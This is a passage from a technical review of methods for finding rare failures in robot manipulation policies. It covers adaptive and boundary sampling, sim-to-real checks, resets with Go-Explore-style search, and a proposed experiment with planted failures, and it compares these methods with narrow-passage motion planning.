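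Sagar and colleagues tested the method on 500 pairs of one success and one failure. It ranked the failure as riskier 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o with five examples. On 21 changes that were not in its training data, its accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task.

These comparisons don't show that reinforcement learning finds failures faster than random testing. With only 21 changes, a tester could try each one 50 times and measure every failure rate directly in 1,050 rollouts. An adversary is more useful when changes can be combined, since choosing just three of the 21 gives 1,330 combinations.

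### Sampling near the boundary

ROBOGATE uses a simple multi-resolution search to map where a policy starts to fail. Kim first ran 10,000 evenly spread tests of an arm with a two-fingered gripper, then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept the part of the range where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. Kim then spread another 10,000 tests over the narrowed ranges, reserving 30% of these tests for heavy, slippery objects.

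This adaptive stage found 3,615 failures, compared with 6,668 in the first stage, as expected from a method that aims for the boundary. It was meant to improve a model that predicts the risk of failure. Kim evaluated the model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The AUC rose from 0.754 with the evenly spread tests to 0.780 with both sets. Combining the sets doubled the number of tests, so the gain may come partly from having more data. Kim also lists 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread tests, but that is the same figure as for the first 10,000. The figure for 20,000 boundary tests, 0.760, is an estimate. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adding boundary tests is better than adding more evenly spread ones.

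The tests also used a scripted controller that failed two-thirds of the time, so they provide little evidence about learned policies with rare failures. The method could easily miss such failures because it examines one parameter at a time. Suppose a policy fails only when friction is in its lowest tenth and mass is in its highest tenth. The failures fill 1% of the space, but the success rate is 90% in both the lowest friction bin and the highest mass bin. Neither rate is between 30% and 70%, so the method would instead use ranges that Kim set in advance from general knowledge of the task.

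Kim also fitted a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time, where $m$ is the object's mass in kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419\,m}{3.691-1.400\,m}.$$

The formula gives a required friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although Kim states 0.62 for the 1 kg object. Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction is higher than any value in the tests. An engineer should check such a formula against new tests before using it to set operating limits.

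### From simulation to hardware

Goel and colleagues 3D-printed some of the shapes that caused failures in simulation and tested them on real robot arms, running 40 trials per plug shape and 20 per household object.

| Task | Original shape | Changed shape |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% |
| Inserting a plug, second shape | 90% | 55% |
| Grasping a mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
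| Grasping a screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

The simulator had predicted success rates of 25% and 45% for the two plug shapes, close to the real results. After further training in simulation on each shape, the policies succeeded 90% and 82.5% of the time on the real robot.

These trials show that failures found in simulation can also occur in the real world. They don't show how many real failures the simulator misses, because Goel and colleagues did not print changed shapes that had passed in simulation.

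Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, looked for such missed failures. Their robot arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target. It used a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The scenario was the block's starting position on the table. Their method works as follows:

1. Simulate 900 starting positions at several levels of noise and mark those where the policy fails.
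2. Run the real robot from ten positions outside the marked area, choosing positions from which the block moves widely in simulation.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the simulated failures and the hardware results.
4. Run the robot from ten more positions that the model considers safe and that are far from earlier tests, refitting the model after each run.

They then tested the robot from 20 random positions. A predictor trained only on simulation caught one of the nine failures (11%), and the one that also used the 20 hardware runs caught eight (89%). The better predictor raised two false alarms in the 11 successful runs, compared with one for the other.

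Most of the missed failures happened because the arm could not reach far enough, a limit that the simulator did not model but a better one could have. Parashar and colleagues also did not test a predictor trained on the hardware runs alone. With only two numbers to vary, 20 runs might have been enough without any simulation. Still, their result is consistent with the test of RADIUM's race car, which failed more often on hardware than in simulation.

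The changes that cause failures may differ between simulation and hardware. New lighting had no effect on π0.5's overall success rate in simulation. In *ΔWAM*'s hardware tests, π0.5 had to move ingredients in a given order, and its average progress score fell from 0.73 under normal light to 0.10 under green light. The size of this drop is uncertain because each condition had only three trials and this version of π0.5 was trained differently from the one tested in simulation.

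Policies can also fail when they are moved from one simulator to another. Kim trained Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO tasks, where it succeeded 97.65% of the time, then ran it on 68 scenarios in a different simulator. It missed the object in all 68. Six other VLAs also failed every scenario, while a scripted controller solved them all.

Kim attributes the gap to differences in graphics, physics and objects, but a mistake in connecting the policy to the simulator could also cause it. Kim suspects that one of the other VLAs, which hit something in 66 of the 68 scenarios, received the wrong scale for its movements. The scripted controller's success shows that the tasks are possible, but not that the VLAs received suitable images. Before searching for rare failures in a new simulator, a tester should check that the policy can complete an ordinary task there.

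## Whether the narrow-passage difficulty carries over to policy testing

A roadmap planner misses a path, and a tester who samples uniformly misses a failure, if no sample lands in some small region. Whether the planners' narrow-passage problem and its remedies carry over to testing depends mostly on whether the tester can set up the failure directly or has to steer the robot into it.

### What small volume explains

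Small regions are equally hard to hit in both fields. The corridor in the two-chamber example fills 0.7% of the free space, so a planner needs about 134 free samples on average to place one node in it. A tester needs the same number to find a failure that fills the same share of the scenario space. The evidence for this part of the comparison is strong. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid rarely fell, and uniform sampling never violated many of the requirements in the benchmark by Ernst and Fejlek.

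Guidance can help in both fields, but it relies on different knowledge. The Gaussian sampler that made the planner of Hsu and colleagues 92 times faster picks points near the boundary of the free space. Random pairs of points often straddle that boundary because obstacles are large, but a rare failure region has very little boundary. For the four-dimensional cube of side 0.1, a random pair of points 0.01 apart straddles the boundary only about a third as often as a single random point hits the cube. The sampler would therefore make the first failure harder to find. This is an inference from geometry, since Hsu and colleagues tested the sampler only on motion planning.

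The general principle of sampling more densely where something suggests trouble does carry over. Uesato and colleagues got a 3,100-fold gain from it, but they had records of earlier failures. Without such knowledge, the gain can vanish. In Lin and colleagues' cart-and-pole experiment, four adaptive methods needed more tests than random sampling.

### Entering a region and crossing a passage

A failure region only has to be entered. A passage has to be crossed, and that can take many more samples. Suppose a winding passage has five straight sections, each with 0.1% of the space, and the roadmap needs a node in every section. The average number of uniform draws is

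$$1000\left(\tfrac15+\tfrac14+\tfrac13+\tfrac12+1\right)\approx 2{,}283 .$$

If the same five sections formed a failure region, a tester would need 200 draws on average to find a failure. The planner needs about 11 times as many because it also has to connect the two sides, which is the difficulty that expansiveness measures.

A tester who can set the scenario directly avoids this extra work. To test a slippery object at the edge of the table, the tester puts it there, whether or not a continuous series of easier scenarios leads to that scenario.

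But setting the scenario directly may miss failures that occur only when something changes during a run. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested this on ten manipulation policies that carried out chains of five instructions in simulation. Each case had three runs with identical actions up to the start of one instruction. In the first run, nothing changed. In the second, a change was in place when the instruction began. In the third, the same change occurred while the robot was moving, usually just before the grasp.

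Changes to what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera or sensor noise, reduced success by 5.4 percentage points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were made at the start. For physical changes, such as a moved object or a push on the arm, timing made no detectable difference (mid-motion changes were 0.6 points more harmful, with a 95% interval from 2.2 more to 0.9 less). A tester making a single change therefore loses little on average by making it at the start. But the experiment made only one change per case and did not search for the worst moment to make it, so it can't rule out failures that need several well-timed disturbances.

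### The price of a check

Collision checks also take far less time than rollouts. Huang, Gao and Li (2026), in *VAMP-MR*, measured 9 to 15 microseconds to check one configuration of several seven-joint arms on a laptop processor. A standard library took 100 to 380 microseconds. Kim's workstation averaged 1.7 seconds per rollout, enough time for about 110,000 checks at 15 microseconds each.

This makes the same small volume a much bigger problem for a tester. If a region fills one ten-millionth of the space, uniform sampling takes two and a half minutes on average to hit it with collision checks at 15 microseconds each, but more than six months with rollouts on Kim's workstation.

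When each rollout takes a lot of time or computation, a search can also spend more computing time choosing each test, as Uesato and colleagues did with their failure predictor. This difference from planning is a reason to doubt that planning algorithms will transfer unchanged, but also to choose tests more carefully.

### Failures that need several disturbances

The narrow-passage difficulty returns when a failure needs a series of events. Suppose a robot arm drops an object only after five successive disturbances, each of which must fall in a window covering 10% of its range. A random sequence succeeds with probability

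$$0.1^5=0.00001,$$

or once in 100,000 tries. Uniform sampling needs 299,572 sequences for a 95% chance of finding the failure.

Now suppose the tester can save the simulator's state and can recognise when a disturbance has brought the robot closer to failure.

1. Try random values for the first disturbance until one lands in its window. This takes ten tests on average.
2. Save the resulting state.
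3. From that state, try values for the second disturbance, which takes another ten tests.
4. Repeat for the remaining three.

The total is 50 tests on average, or 89 for a 95% chance of success. Each test is also shorter because it simulates only one disturbance. In general, with $k$ windows that each cover a share $w$ of their range, random sequences take $1/w^k$ tries on average and the step-by-step search takes $k/w$.

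Here the tester does have a passage to cross, because the robot starts in ordinary states and the search must get through a series of narrow openings to reach the failure. In one respect the tester is worse off than a roadmap planner, which can place a node in the middle of a passage without travelling there. A tester who writes an arbitrary mid-run state into the simulator may create one that the robot could never reach. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore built the 2,000 recovery scenarios in *RoboRecover* only from states that arose through the robot's own interaction with the scene.

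The arithmetic is exact, but it applies only if failures with this structure exist, as several experiments suggest they do. For example, Ernst and Fejlek's RRT was the weakest method overall in their benchmark, but it did well on the integrator's outer limits, which only a long series of extreme inputs can exceed.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested a case closer to the example. They used another version of the crosswalk test, without the usual reward for bringing the pedestrian closer to the car. With 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, Monte Carlo tree search and Go-Explore found collisions, but deep reinforcement learning found none. When the researchers divided the same five seconds into 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, only Go-Explore found collisions. The physical situation was the same, so the longer sequence alone seems to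 have made tree search fail. However, the study does not report how much results varied across repeated runs, and the car followed a hand-written driving model.

Go-Explore is an algorithm that saves the states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for video games and also tested it on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular one of four shelves, two of which had latched doors, and it earned a reward only for completing the whole task. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore restored saved simulator states, took random actions from them and found solutions for all four shelves.

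One comparison in that study helps separate the effect of reset from that of recognizing progress. Ecoffet and colleagues gave another algorithm the same description of progress and rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar states, but it could not jump back to them. It found no reward, even with 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore. Reset may not explain the whole difference, because this algorithm also had to learn a policy as it went. The target was also a success, so applying the result to failures is an inference, though a plausible one, because both searches need a series of correct steps.

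### What removes the gain

**Loss of reset.** Losing the ability to save states does little harm if the tester can replay the same disturbances exactly. In the five-disturbance example, the search still takes 50 tests, and the number of simulated disturbances rises only from 50 to 150. The harm comes from replay that doesn't repeat. Suppose each replayed disturbance has the intended effect with probability $r$. The average number of tests is then

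$$10\left(1+\frac1r+\frac1{r^2}+\frac1{r^3}+\frac1{r^4}\right).$$

| Chance that a replayed step works | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 90% | 62 |
| 50% | 310 |
| 10% | 111,110 |

At 10%, replaying a good beginning is no better than drawing a new one, and the gain is gone.

Current simulators seem to be near the top of this table, at least for ordinary runs. Pakdamansavoji found that restoring a saved state in the CALVIN simulator could shift it by up to 1 cm, so replayed every run from the beginning in a fresh process. Of 293 control runs in which nothing was changed, 283 matched the original exactly and 290 had the same outcome.

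States close to failure may be harder to reproduce. Li and colleagues report that some difficult states were sensitive to replay errors. They kept a scenario only if the gripper and the objects returned to within 2 mm of their original positions. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but a tester who applied it might discard the states most worth exploring, such as those in which an object is about to slip.

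Resetting to a saved state helps little if the tester can't tell which states are closer to a failure. Suppose the range of each of the five disturbances is divided into ten windows, giving 100,000 combinations, and the only signal is pass or fail at the end. By the single-cell argument, the search tests about 50,000 combinations on average. Tests that begin with the same disturbances can share saved states, which reduces the number of simulated disturbances from about 250,000 to 56,000. This is a 4.5-fold saving, compared with the 2,000-fold reduction in tests when progress is visible.

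Partial information is still valuable. If the tester can recognise progress only after the second and fourth disturbances, the search takes $100+100+10=210$ tests.

Theoretical work in reinforcement learning also supports this, using the term "local access" for the ability to return to states already visited. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that local access allows efficient learning in settings where nobody had shown it was possible without resets. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that guarantees of efficient learning with local access had mostly been limited to linear models.

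*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) gives a case where resets aren't enough. Its environment is like a combination lock with a hidden key of $L$ binary actions. The number of runs needed from the ordinary start grows exponentially with $L$, and even with resets, the best policy can't be learned efficiently. The lock's observations don't directly reveal its state, which fits the point about progress. But the result is about learning a policy, so applying it to failure search is an inference.

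In Ecoffet and colleagues' experiments on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, scores depended heavily on how the search described progress. Policies trained from Go-Explore's discoveries averaged about 44,000 points when the algorithm grouped states by shrunken images of the screen, and 1.7 million when it grouped them by room, position, level and keys. The equivalent in robot testing would be to record the grip on the object as well as the gripper's position. An RRT that leaves out such a variable can block its own progress, as it did on the integrator.

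Koren and Kochenderfer's result is a partial exception. Their version of Go-Explore grouped points in a run only by the step number and the latest disturbance, and ignored where the pedestrian was. It still found collisions in the long scenario. A search may therefore benefit just from reusing the long beginnings of earlier runs, at least when the failure isn't extremely rare.

If the policy returns the robot to normal before the next disturbance arrives, the saved state is an ordinary one and the search has nothing to build on. The five-step failure then can't occur in that form. A different failure may remain, in which five properties of a single push, such as its strength, direction and timing, must all be right at once. It could have the same probability of one in 100,000, but resetting would not help because there would be no intermediate state to save. The tester would need a graded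 score or some other guidance.

Current manipulation policies correct some disturbances and not others. In Pakdamansavoji's tests, they recovered from most pushes on the arm, which lowered success by only 4.2 percentage points on average. They do much worse once a mistake has changed the scene. Li and colleagues tested six policies on LIBERO tasks. All six succeeded at least 85% of the time from normal starts, but the best recovered in only 64% of the scenarios that began after a mistake. One policy's success rate fell from 98.8% to 48%. These are not recovery rates for typical mistakes, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios from which four reference policies recovered between 10% and 90% of the time.

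These results and Liu and colleagues' similar findings suggest that many failures of current policies need only one effective disturbance rather than five. If so, tree search is less useful here than the example implies. It would become more useful as policies learn to recover from single mistakes and the remaining failures need longer sequences of disturbances. Neither study measured how many disturbances a failure needs, so these conclusions are inferences.

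### A motion planner with a policy inside

Narrow passages and learned policies occur together in one kind of system, a planner that uses a learned policy to move the robot. *PoliMop* (Fassbind, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) presents an RRT for walking and wheeled robots in which a control policy carries out every move. The walking robots' policies are learned. Like an RRT that searches for failures, the planner grows its tree from saved simulator states. It turns each sampled target into a command for the policy to carry out, such as a forward speed and a turning rate, instead of applying a random disturbance. It keeps the result if the robot stayed upright and hit nothing it shouldn't. Otherwise, it penalises the node and eventually removes branches that keep failing.

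Whether a route exists depends on the policy as well as the scene. A quadruped with a parkour policy climbed a low stair in every trial, and one without it never did. Only the humanoid climbed a high stair. Retraining a policy could therefore open or close the route to a failure, so a search tree grown with the old policy might no longer be valid.

Fassbind and colleagues also tested guided sampling. They first planned a path for a simple moving point, then drew half of the samples from the next waypoints along that path. Each setting had 660 planning problems.

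| Sampling | Success | Average time, including the guide path |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | 99.7% | 34 s |
| Unguided | 95.6% | 92 s |
| Guided by a path that doesn't lead to the goal | 92.6% | 136 s |

Good guidance made the planner 2.7 times faster, and bad guidance made it about 1.5 times slower. The 2.7-fold speedup is much smaller than the 92-fold speedup in the corridor experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. Fassbind and colleagues included narrow passages among many other scenes and did not vary their width, so the average is weak evidence of how much guidance helps in the hardest passages.

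PoliMop shows that searching a tree of policy rollouts can find paths through complicated scenes when reset is available and distance to the goal is a fair measure of progress, but it doesn't show that such a search finds rare failures. The planner removes branches that lead to falls, whereas a tester would need to keep them and replace distance to the goal with a measure of how close the robot is to falling, which is usually harder to define. Fassbind and colleagues have no proof that their planner eventually finds a path whenever one exists, and they tested it only in simulation.

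### An experiment that would decide the matter

Existing comparisons are hard to interpret because policies, failure rates, scores and resets all differ between studies, and nobody knows the true shape of most failure regions. A better experiment would plant failures of known size in a policy that otherwise works.

The crucial comparison is between failures with the same volume but different numbers of steps. For a volume of one in 10,000, the theory predicts these averages:

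| Successive windows | Width of each window | Uniform sampling | Step-by-step search with reset and visible progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 10% | 10,000 | 40 |

Three more regions of the same volume would depend only on the starting scenario: a thin slab that is tight in one parameter, a cube that is tight in four, and a set of ten small, separate cubes. Comparing these regions would show whether shape and connectedness matter when there is no sequence to build. Salzman and colleagues found that the number of tight directions matters for some planners, and the slab and the single cube would test whether it also matters for testers.

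The experimenters would vary two other factors separately:

- **Reset:** exact saved states, replay with small errors, or a fresh random start every time.
- **Score:** one that improves as the failure gets closer, one that stays flat, or one that leads away from it.

Reset makes no difference to the three scenario regions, so they need only three conditions each. The three sequence regions need nine each, which brings the total for all six regions to 36. Every method would get the same budget of 10,000 full-length rollouts, with partial runs counted by the steps they simulate. The methods should include at least multi-resolution sampling, CMA-ES, an RRT and Go-Explore. Uniform sampling needs no runs because its results can be calculated exactly from the known volume.

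With 30 repeats per condition, each method would use at most 10.8 million rollouts. At a tenth of a second per rollout, as in Kang and colleagues' tests of the two-legged walker, that would take about 12 days on one machine. The number of tests before a first failure varies widely, so the average over 30 repeats would typically have an error of roughly 18%, which is small enough to distinguish an average of 40 tests from one of 200 or 10,000.

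The experimenters should plant a weakness that acts through the physics. For example, they could switch off the policy's corrections in a small range of states, so that each successful disturbance leaves the object slightly looser in the gripper. A search would then have to detect progress from the same signals it would have in a real test. If a hidden counter recorded which windows the search had hit, the result would follow from arithmetic, but that version would serve as the control in which progress is invisible. By changing the time between disturbances, the experimenters could also measure how much the policy's own corrections reduce the gain. They should count only planted failures, since the policy will also have failures of its own.

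Pakdamansavoji's study is a good model for the analysis because it fixed its hypotheses and analysis code before running 1,526 held-out cases per policy, and checked that runs with no change reproduced the original. The main hypothesis would be that tree search gains more as the number of windows rises, but only when it has both reset and a usable sign of progress. If tree search did equally well on all the sequence regions, small volume would be the whole explanation and the comparison with narrow passages would add nothing. If it also beat the other methods on the scenario regions, the comparison would apply more widely than argued here.

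A small follow-up experiment could show how often real failures need a sequence of disturbances, which planted failures can't show. The experimenters would take a real failure found by a search and replace each disturbance in turn with 100 random values, replaying the rest unchanged. If 10 of the 100 still led to the failure, that disturbance's window would cover about 10% of its range. A disturbance that could take any value would not be part of the failure. For a failure with 30 disturbances, this would take 3,000 rollouts and show whether several disturbances must fall within narrow windows or only one.
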